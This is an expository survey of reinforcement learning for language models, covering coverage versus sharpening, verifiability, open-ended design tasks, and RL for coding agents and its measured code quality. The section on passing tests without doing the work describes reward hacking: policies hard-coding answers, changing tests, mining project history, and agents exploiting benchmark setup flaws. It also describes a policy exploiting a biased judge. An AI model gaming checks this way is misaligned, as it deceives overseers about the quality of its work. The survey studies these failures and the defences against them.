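Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to raise coverage. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find out which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. They then chose 20 problems near the edge of its ability, half of them rarely solved and half just out of reach. The model learned to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions to these problems, then trained with ordinary RL on problems of suitable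 difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times, measuring the model's ability again each time.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary RL varied widely between models. On the 500 competition problems, ordinary RL cut one model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. On the 2025 AIME, ordinary RL raised another model's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

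Coverage can therefore grow, sometimes even under ordinary RL. The curriculum's gains do not show that RL can achieve this alone, because a teacher supplied the worked solutions. The model became able to solve some of the problems by imitating those solutions, and RL then made it more reliable at solving them.

Another approach is to learn from failed attempts. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that pass@k, measured at the end of training, cannot show when a problem first became solvable. Its method ranks the failed attempts in a group and gives them different weights, so the model can learn before its first success.

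### What the small studies leave open

Nearly all the evidence for sharpening comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained for hundreds of steps on math problems with short answers. Some tests are tiny. *What Broke & Why* calls its result "decisive" after testing a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 problems. RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, less than one problem's worth, and the base model was ahead at 64 attempts.

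Frontier laboratories train larger models with far more computing power, on tasks where an agent can run code, see the result and try again. Their systems have solved contest problems that no human finalist solved and proved theorems that nobody had proved. These results rule out copying a finished solution, but they don't settle whether reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already had. That question requires comparing each model with its own base model, and the laboratories have not published pass@k for the base models on those problems.

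Both accounts could also be true of the same result. Suppose a proof takes 20 correct decisions, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It would find the proof about once in 100 trillion attempts. If RL raised the success rate for each decision to 80%, the model would find the proof in 1.2% of attempts and have a 69% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts. RL would only have made the model more likely to choose options it already considered, but the model would then be likely to find a proof that was practically impossible for it before.

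The model could not learn this by attempting the full proof, because it would never receive a reward. But the base model solves a problem that needs only two such decisions 4% of the time, which is often enough for RL to improve how it makes them. If the same decisions recur in longer problems, practice on short ones can make the longer ones solvable.

### When a more likely answer is enough

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its base model during RL. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training of this kind mainly reweights behaviour that the base model already has, unless something makes the model explore beyond it. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

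$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the base model and $R$ is the reward. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and $\beta$ is 0.2, a 5% success rate becomes 89%. A rate of one in 10,000 becomes 1.5%, and a rate of zero stays at zero. The middle case is the interesting one. A hundred attempts would have had a 1% chance of including a success before training, and a 77% chance afterwards. The formula describes perfect training, however, and real training would need about 10,000 attempts to see the first success.

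Reweighting can take a model past every human example, because the model's possible answers include combinations that no person has written. If one attempt in a hundred beats the best human solution, RL can make that answer the usual one, so the model normally beats people using only answers the base model could already produce. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' untrained model came close to this case when its best attempt beat the human record on Erdős's overlap problem, though it fell far short on the matrix routine.

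When the base model almost never produces a good solution, as with the matrix routine, finding one through more attempts takes a lot of compute. Developers can instead give the model easier versions of the task, partial credit or a few demonstrations, and then use RL to build on the first successes.

A score with many possible values avoids the problem of identical rewards. Eight pages for the neighbourhood bakery would rarely get exactly the same score, so RL would nearly always have a better page to reinforce. But it could only reinforce pages that the policy had made. If an excellent design needs several unusual choices that each make the page worse on their own, training will discourage every one of them before the policy combines them. AlphaStar's designers met the same difficulty with aircraft in StarCraft II and relied on human games to overcome it.

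## What makes a software or design task open-ended

The bakery's web page differs from the median function in two ways, and people call a task "open-ended" because of either difference. There are far more good web pages than good median functions. Ten tests are enough to establish whether a median function works, but people have no agreed way to decide which of two working pages is better.

### Many solutions or no settled measure

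A task can have an enormous number of solutions and still have an exact score. In the AtCoder delivery problem, for example, a computer can add up the length of any route. *ALE-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of many such problems from past AtCoder contests. This kind of openness is no obstacle to RL, because it leaves room for a better answer than anyone has found, and the score shows when the policy has found one.

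But a task with only two possible answers can lack a settled measure. Suppose the bakery's owner has two designs, and 70% of customers prefer the blue one. A checker that always picks the blue design agrees with a randomly chosen customer 70% of the time, and no checker that sees only the designs can do better. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that where people irreducibly disagree, no checker that always returns the same verdict can be perfectly accurate.

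If 70% of customers prefer one of two designs, asking more customers would measure that share more precisely, but the rest would still prefer the other design. Before anyone can train a model on the answers, someone has to decide whether to go by the majority's preference, and an owner who wants to attract new customers might decide not to. Only the lack of a settled measure of quality makes a task open-ended in the sense that matters for RL.

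### Six tasks on the two scales

| Task | Number of good solutions | How settled the measure is |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic contest | Practically unlimited | Fully, by an exact score |
| Speeding up a program | Very many | Mostly, by running time |
| Copying an existing program exactly | Many programs, one behaviour | Fully in principle, by comparison with the original |
| Fixing a reported bug | Several | Mostly, by whether the fault goes away and nothing else breaks |
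| Designing a library that others will build on | Very many | Partly, because programmers disagree |
| Inventing a new application or game | Unlimited | Hardly at all, because even the goal is open |

A stopwatch can measure how fast a program runs, but not whether the extra speed is worth the tradeoffs. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out that speed competes with memory use and readability, and that the right balance depends on the project. TTT-Discover's matrix routine similarly trades precision for speed.

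Copying tasks have the clearest goal. In *ProgramBench* (2026), an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The instructions, which *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reproduces, require every command-line option, output format and edge case. Testers can get as many correct answers as they want by running the original program on more inputs. But the tests are still finite, and *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which has agents rebuild circuits, notes that a copy can match on every input tried so far and differ on the next. ProgramBench also compares only inputs and outputs, so a copy with unreadable code scores as well as a readable one. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) sets a harder version in which the agent must discover what an unfamiliar application does by using its interface as a person would.

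Fixing bugs is more open-ended than it looks. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, accepts a fix if it passes a set of tests. According to *Veritas* (2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. They discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

People disagree about what makes a good library, which is a collection of code that other programmers reuse. Moving repeated code into a shared function avoids duplication but can make each program harder to follow. Gu and colleagues mention a rule of thumb, to wait until the same code has appeared three times, but it isn't a strict rule. Calçado (2026), in *Every Trick in the Book*, writes that books on good software disagree with one another. In his view, models already know every documented way to write a given component but have trouble choosing the right one for a particular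 application. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) tested agents on merging several codebases into one reusable library. Even the strongest agents of mid-2025 did this poorly for whole repositories.

Inventing an application also requires judging whether it should exist. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an interview transcript, Karpathy describes building MenuGen, an app that takes a photo of a restaurant menu and shows pictures of the dishes. He later saw that a single request to an image model could add the pictures straight onto the photo, and concluded that his app had no reason to exist, which he could not have learned by testing its features.

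### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

Some answers, such as a solved sudoku, are much easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* builds on this observation to propose the "verifier's law", which says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily answers can be checked, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make checking easy: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and it ranks solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

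The speed and scale of checking matter because RL needs many attempts. Suppose training takes a million scored attempts. If a check takes two seconds, a thousand machines can do all the checking in about 33 minutes. If a person needs five minutes to judge each attempt, the judging takes about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good test suite for a program. Preparation helps less with other tasks. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

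The law is a rule of thumb, since Wei does not measure the proportion. His evidence is that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties and that AI has solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because researchers then have few records of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

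Karpathy made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. For an AI system to practise a task, he argues, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. He writes that older software automated what people could specify step by step, while neural networks automate what people can verify. He expects AI to improve quickly on checkable tasks, possibly beyond the top experts, while creative and strategic work lags. On tasks that nobody can check, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that happen to generalise.

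By 2026 Karpathy had added a second factor, whether the laboratories care about the task. Code is both easy to check and valuable, so developers have built many training environments for it. He recalled that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 because somebody at OpenAI had put a large amount of chess data into pretraining. Fast progress on a task can therefore reflect investment as well as ease of checking, and the two are hard to separate because companies invest where they expect results.

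### The list applied to the six tasks

The table scores the six tasks against Wei's list. The entries are rough judgements, and a particular task could differ.

| Task | Agreement on what is good | Fast check | Many checks at once | Tracks real quality | Ranks results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic contest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speeding up a program | On speed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
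| Copying a program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Except on untested inputs | By share of tests passed |
| Fixing a bug | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Tests reject some valid fixes | Usually pass or fail |
| Designing a library | Partly | No, it can take years | No | Weakly | Roughly |
| Inventing an application or game | No | Only for parts | Only for parts | Weakly | Only through people's choices |

The heuristic contest allows as many different solutions as almost any design task, yet it meets all five conditions, and OpenAI's system finished far ahead of the human finalists there. A library can also be written in many ways, but its quality may become clear only after other programmers have built on it and then needed to change something.

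Wei might rate the last row more generously. He says that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but that any layperson can quickly check whether it works. This is true of the obvious functions, but *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an online essay, argues that most products are bad in ways buyers don't notice because they don't know what to look for, so sellers have little reason to fix them.

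For example, users of Karpathy's app MenuGen signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment service. The coding agent wrote code that matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would not have received the credits. A layperson who tested the site with one address would not have noticed the problem.

Sometimes only one person can check the work. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly on Karpathy's argument describes how Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have spotted. The commentary suggests that checking AI's work might be harder than training the models. Much commissioned design has the same difficulty. The bakery's owner, for example, may be the only person who knows whether a page suits the shop.

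### The argument against transfer

Sceptics can build on these ideas to argue that success in games and contests will not carry over to creative work:

1. RL takes AI systems past the best people where the reward is exact, cheap, fast and hard to cheat.
2. Creative software and design offer no such reward.
3. Skill gained on scored tasks does not carry over to creative ones.

Their conclusion that RL will not take AI past human examples in creative software and design doesn't quite follow from the premises as worded. RL might also surpass people with a rougher reward, though more slowly, so the first premise needs the words "only where".

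A single policy would refute that stronger wording if it learned from an inexact reward, such as a reward model's scores, and independent experts preferred its work to the best human work. Researchers would also have to give the base model as many attempts as the trained policy, to rule out search as the explanation.

The weaker wording would fail if RL regularly stalled below the best people despite an exact reward and some early successes to learn from. So far the evidence mostly supports it. For instance, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a policy trained with rewards from software that checks whether code is provably correct. Its score on DafnyBench, a benchmark of such problems, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. This is a large gain, but the score doesn't show how the policy compares with the best programmers. Even with such a strict check, the researchers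 added an integrity audit that could overrule it.

To refute the premise that creative work offers no suitable reward, somebody would have to build an automatic judge that agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The judge would also have to keep agreeing with them after a policy had trained against it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, explain why the second condition is harder to meet. They split a judge's error into two parts:

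$$R(x,y)-Q(x,y)=\varepsilon(x,y)+b(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the judge's score for output $y$ on task $x$, $Q$ is the true quality, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $b$ is systematic bias. Noise makes training less efficient, but it averages out. If a judge's scores are typically off by two points at random, averaging 16 independent scores cuts the error to half a point. Bias does not average out. Suppose a judge adds three points to any page with a large photo at the top. A page worth 7 without the photo gets 7, and a page worth 5 with the photo gets 8, however many times the judge scores them. The policy learns to add the photo, and more computing power only teaches it faster.

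Karpathy partly rejects this premise. In the 2026 interview he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing, a council of model judges would probably give something reasonable. He suspects that models lack taste because RL includes no reward for it, or no good one, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to changing that. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the policy's choice. But someone still has to decide which option is right, and picking a good design is easier than making one.

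The premise about carry-over is easier to test in principle. Researchers could train a model with RL on scored tasks alone, then ask people to compare its creative work with the original model's, without telling them which is which. If people consistently preferred the trained model's work, the premise would be false. Researchers can't run this test on commercial models, because developers usually also train them on human preferences.

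Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL gives limited evidence that skills carry over to new tasks. The policy improved on three sets of problems it had not trained on, including one in a proof language it had never seen, but all of these were scored tasks closely related to the ones in training. Karpathy's experience suggests that skills carry over less well. He reported that models which are excellent at making code work still write bloated code with awkward abstractions. When he tried to reduce a language-model training program to its simplest form, the models could not keep simplifying it, however often he asked. This is one programmer's account of the models available in early 2026.

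### Dividing creative work into checkable parts

Parts of a game or web page may have exact checks even if the whole does not. Kim, a blogger, notes that people can often verify subproblems when they cannot verify the whole, and that an agent could build such checks as it works. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a game engine, the software that runs a game, which can check whether objects overlap, whether a script fails and whether a test player can reach a goal, but not whether a scene has the right mood.

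An engineer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this with web design and a complete application. For web design, the engineer replaced the question of whether a page is beautiful with four criteria: coherent design, originality, technical craft and ease of use. One Claude agent built a page. Another opened it in a browser, scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique, which the first agent used to revise the page. This continued for 5 to 15 rounds. In one run, the system had a polished but predictable page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional gallery, with art on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

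For the application, the engineer asked in one sentence for a tool for making simple video games. A single agent produced one in which the game characters did not respond to the controls. A team of agents expanded the request into 16 features and agreed on a checklist before building each stage. The checklist for the level editor stage had 27 criteria. The team's version cost over 20 times as much, but its games ran. Claude's weights never changed, so this was feedback at test time, not RL. The scores used as feedback could also serve as a rubric reward, which comes from a model that grades work against written criteria.

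Dividing the work would help RL the way partial credit on a test suite does. A policy that meets each of the 27 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in only about 6% of attempts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, about 62% of groups of eight attempts would then contain no success. Counting the criteria met would give the policy something to learn from in nearly every group.

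The division also missed some requirements. The finished tool built a level with a wall that the player could not jump over. A test of whether the player can reach the end would have caught this, so the list was incomplete. The tool also failed to guide users to create characters before placing them in a level, a requirement that is harder to anticipate. Veritas gives a similar example from customer service, where an agent issuing a refund must get confirmation first and report back afterwards, although the request mentions neither.

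Some problems would remain however long the list of criteria grew. Scores generally rose from round to round, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version of a page to the last one. Telling the agents that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. The criterion for coherent design is whether the page feels like a whole instead of a collection of parts, so the judge still has to make an overall judgment.

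The judge was also tuned to one engineer's taste. Early versions found real faults but approved the work anyway, so the engineer read the records, looked for verdicts they disagreed with, and rewrote the instructions over several rounds. Alperen Keles, who writes about verification, doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, a developer accepts or rejects each finished scene, and the game engine subtracts points for faults such as overlapping objects. Their system got the highest score on 200 test edits to game scenes, a much narrower task than inventing a game. The engine can check every attempt, but a developer has time to judge only some, so the system gets the least feedback on mood and fun, which the engine cannot measure.

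## Passing tests and writing good software

Software projects have the same imbalance as Zhou and colleagues' game scenes. A computer can run a project's tests thousands of times a day, but maintainers must read proposed changes one at a time. Researchers applying RL to real codebases have therefore relied mostly on automatic checks, which measure only part of what makes software good.

### Rewarding resemblance to the human fix

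Programmers usually change a shared project by submitting a pull request, which is a proposed change, or patch. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the code or ask for revisions. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, keeps a public record of these requests. For *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) copied 4.6 million projects from GitHub and collected about 11 million merged pull requests.

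The researchers trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on pull requests that fixed a reported bug. The model received the bug report and the full text of the files the programmer had changed, and it wrote its own patch. They also gave it some related files that needed no change, because a model given only the changed files learned to edit every file it received.

Wei and colleagues rewarded the model for writing a patch that resembled the programmer's. They did not run the code, because running real projects takes a lot of compute and many lack a working test environment. A badly formatted patch scored −1, and any other patch scored between 0 and 1. A standard Python function computed this score as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both patches.

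Suppose the programmer's fix was the line `return total / len(prices)`. Only an exact copy scores 1. The line `return total * len(prices)` is wrong but scores 0.96 because it differs by one character. The line `return mean(prices)` scores 0.76, even though it is correct wherever a `mean` function is available.

In this form of RL, the policy has to work out its own reasoning, since the records contain only the finished patches. But as with imitation, the best it can do is reproduce what people wrote. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage different patches that work equally well. In a stricter version that rewarded only exact copies, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training.

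On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench bugs that people had checked, each model got the right files and one attempt per bug. The original model fixed 5.4%, a version fine-tuned on worked examples fixed 29.6%, and the RL-trained version fixed 34.8%. The original model put only 12.2% of its patches in the required format, so the RL-trained version's five-point lead over the fine-tuned one is a better measure of what RL added than its lead over the original. The RL-trained version fixed 41.0% when it wrote 500 patches per bug and used its own tests to choose one.

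### Planting bugs and repairing them

A test suite gives the same reward to every patch that passes, whether or not it resembles the human one. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) recommends tests as the main reward for fixing bugs wherever a project has them, with similarity only as a supplement. This approach still requires somebody to write the bug reports and the tests.

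*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes a way to do without both. A single 32-billion-parameter model plays two roles. In each role, it gets a copy of a real project with everything needed to run it, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. In the first role, it finds out how to run the tests, damages the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. In the second role, it receives the damaged project and the original versions of those tests, and must make all the tests pass.

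A planted bug counts only if it survives several checks. Tests that used to pass must fail, and undoing the damage to any one file must make at least one test pass again, so the model can't pad a bug with irrelevant edits. The repairing role earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If $s$ is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the planting role earns

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

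If one of eight attempts fixes the bug, the planter earns 0.775. If four do, it earns 0.1, and if seven do, it loses 0.575. This pushes the planter towards bugs that the repairer can fix only occasionally. But training worked almost as well with a reward that only checked whether the bug was valid. The researchers suspect that the repairer's success rate is too noisy a signal for the planter to learn from.

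The kind of bug mattered more. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single value on one line, and it learned little from repairing these bugs. Deleting large pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of changes from the project's history worked best. The researchers also turned failed repairs into new bugs, since these resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident.

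Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than the same model trained with RL on human-written bug reports and tests for the same projects. It also scored higher than a version trained on a fixed collection of bugs saved from earlier self-play. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language and the self-play tasks did not, so the gain did not come from practising the benchmarks' format.

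AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, but this method needs real projects that people wrote. A repair counts as correct when the program passes the tests it passed before the damage, so the original program defines success. The policy may become quicker than the original programmers at repairing their code, or find repairs they wouldn't have thought of, but the reward doesn't favor making the program better than it was.

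Self-play also often produces bugs that the model can't fix in any attempt, which brings back the usual problem with groups of failed attempts. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, used a teacher model's verified results to choose tasks that the student model could learn from. Starting from 101 bug reports, they raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%, 2.6 points higher than self-play without the teacher.

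### What maintainers turn away

All these scores count patches that pass tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge such patches. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

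The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the models to write any. For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so their verdicts are partly a matter of opinion. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

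After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests missed. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

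A patch can behave perfectly and still have a quality problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that the AI company Cognition built with maintainers of 36 open-source projects. One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing code that sent only the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each multi-line warning will move.

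METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Each had one attempt at a patch and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark, its newest model dates from 2025, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches.

METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening: scores based on the maintainers' verdicts rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time. METR also used the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to The Decoder, this was about 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged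 by the maintainers, but these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

### Code that gets harder to extend

Poor code causes the most trouble when somebody has to change it later, and that trouble rarely shows up in a one-off patch. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own code across 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets new requirements and the code it has written so far, but no record of the earlier conversation. In one problem it builds a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, then more elaborate kinds of search, and finally three further languages. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

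The tests are hidden from the agent and check only what the program does, so the agent decides how to organise the code. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, though it met the main requirements at 66.8%. Passing is a strict standard because each checkpoint's tests include all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

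Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass of

$$C\times\sqrt{L}$$

where $L$ is its number of lines and $C$ is its cyclomatic complexity, which goes up by one with each decision point in the code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of nine lines with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 9 each, so erosion is 200 out of 290, or 69%.

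The table compares some of the models with 473 human projects written in Python, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| All agents' code | 0.68 | 0.44 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
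| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and twice as eroded. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. The agents' code also tended to get worse as it grew. Erosion rose in 77% of their runs, compared with 53% of the human projects' histories. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it had a separate, nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

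The comparison over time is less reliable than the comparison of totals, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a single recorded change in a human project may touch only a few lines. The measures are also proxies, and some long functions are clear. Newer models did not always write tidier code. OpenAI's models improved steadily from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus got slightly worse between versions 4.5 and 4.7.

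A reward based only on tests does nothing to prevent this, since untidy code that passes scores as high as neat code. But Orlanski and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell how much of the untidiness came from RL.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

Tests can also reward work that is plainly wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When the reward comes from tests, the policy might hard-code the expected answers, change the tests, or find the real fix in the project's files.

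Suppose a policy genuinely fixes a hard bug in 20% of its attempts, and one attempt in a hundred takes a shortcut that always passes the tests. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is about 0.21. The shortcut's reward is 0.79 above that average, while genuine attempts average slightly below it, so training makes the shortcut more common and genuine attempts a little rarer. If genuine attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the shortcut's reward would be only 0.10 above the average, and training would reinforce it about eight times less strongly. Reward hacking is therefore most likely on hard tasks, where a policy has the most to learn.

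The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents runs in which agents exploited flaws in the benchmark's setup. The center responded by hiding each project's recorded history and blocking network access. Self-play SWE-RL uses similar precautions, erasing the history and restoring the original test files before grading each repair.

Such precautions don't help when the tests are weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review judged that 4.1% of the tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass, while experienced engineers put that share at 9.4%. Other tests were too strict, requiring details of the human solution that weren't in the task description. Using those tests as a reward would bring back the problem with SWE-RL,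 because a correct patch would fail for not resembling the human one.

The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them with incomplete fixes, or by guessing or remembering details of the human solutions.

Agents' own tests can be just as uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix worked. Of 30 merged fixes, nine gave no significant speed-up or made the program slower. These figures show how often a weak check would let bad work through, not how often agents exploit one. They also show that a maintainer's approval is an imperfect measure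 of quality, at least for speed, which reviewers can't judge by reading the code.

### Better instructions and a second look

One reply to this evidence is that the models can write good code but need to be prompted for it. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed common bad habits for the agent to avoid. As the last row of the table shows, GPT-5.5's verbosity fell almost to the human average and its erosion fell below the human average, so the model could already write better code than it did with the ordinary prompt.

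The tidier code worked less often, though. GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints with this prompt, down from 14.8%, and each checkpoint cost about 11% more. Code from most of the models started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

Another reply is that programmers rarely accept an agent's first attempt. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated the probability that maintainers of real projects merge an agent's pull request at 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for Cognition's Devin. The two highest figures are not directly comparable with METR's much worse results, because developers choose which jobs to give an agent and which results to submit.

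*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents to see whether they needed fixing later. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that made the original change also wrote 69.6% of these fixes, so agents can often finish their own work. But the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers merged them, which limits what a review can catch.

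### Credit for intermediate steps

A coding agent may take a hundred actions to fix a bug, and ordinary RL gives all of them the same credit. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, keep a second copy of the project and run the tests on it after every edit while the agent carries on working. They score the state of the project as

$$\Phi=p-0.1\,[\,b>0\,]-0.5\,b$$

where $p$ is the share of the failing tests that now pass and $b$ is the share of the previously passing tests that now fail. The term in square brackets is 1 if anything has broken and 0 otherwise. Each edit earns 0.2 times the change in $\Phi$, on top of the reward for the final result.

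Suppose a bug makes four tests fail while 100 others pass. The agent's first edit fixes two of the four but breaks five others, so $\Phi$ goes from 0 to 0.375 and the edit earns a reward of 0.075. The second edit fixes all the remaining failures, which raises $\Phi$ to 1 and earns 0.125. Breaking something and then repairing it earns no net reward from changes in $\Phi$, because the loss cancels the later gain. Earlier actions get a little credit for later progress, and the agent also earns a small reward for opening the relevant files.

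On SWE-bench Verified, the model fixed 53.6% of bugs before training, 58.2% after ordinary GRPO, and 63.8% after SWE-MILE. The agent took an average of 82 turns with SWE-MILE and 114 with GRPO. SWE-MILE also did better on the more open-ended task of writing whole projects from scratch, scoring 33.1 on one benchmark against 28.0 for GRPO.

These gains are in passing tests more often and with less wasted effort. Cui and colleagues did not measure whether maintainers would prefer the resulting code. The credit they give for opening relevant files also depends on human examples, because for many tasks the relevant files are those the human patch changed.

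### Putting quality into the reward

A developer who wants cleaner code can add a quality score to the reward, but simply averaging it with the test score can favour programs that don't work. If program X passes 60% of its tests and scores 0.9 for readability, while program Y passes every test and scores 0.4, X averages 0.75 and Y 0.70. Masud and colleagues advise counting preferences such as readability only once a program works. For example, a program that fails any test could earn 0, and a working program could earn 1 plus half its readability score. X would then get 0 and Y would get 1.2.

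This arrangement also helps once all of a policy's programs pass. Tests alone would then give them identical rewards, but a quality term makes the rewards differ again, so the policy can keep learning to write better code. The policy learns nothing about quality from groups in which no program works.

The remaining difficulty is measuring quality. Erosion is one possible measure, and a computer can calculate it almost instantly. But a policy could reduce it to zero by splitting a 100-line function into arbitrary pieces, each with a complexity of 10 or less, without making the code easier to follow.

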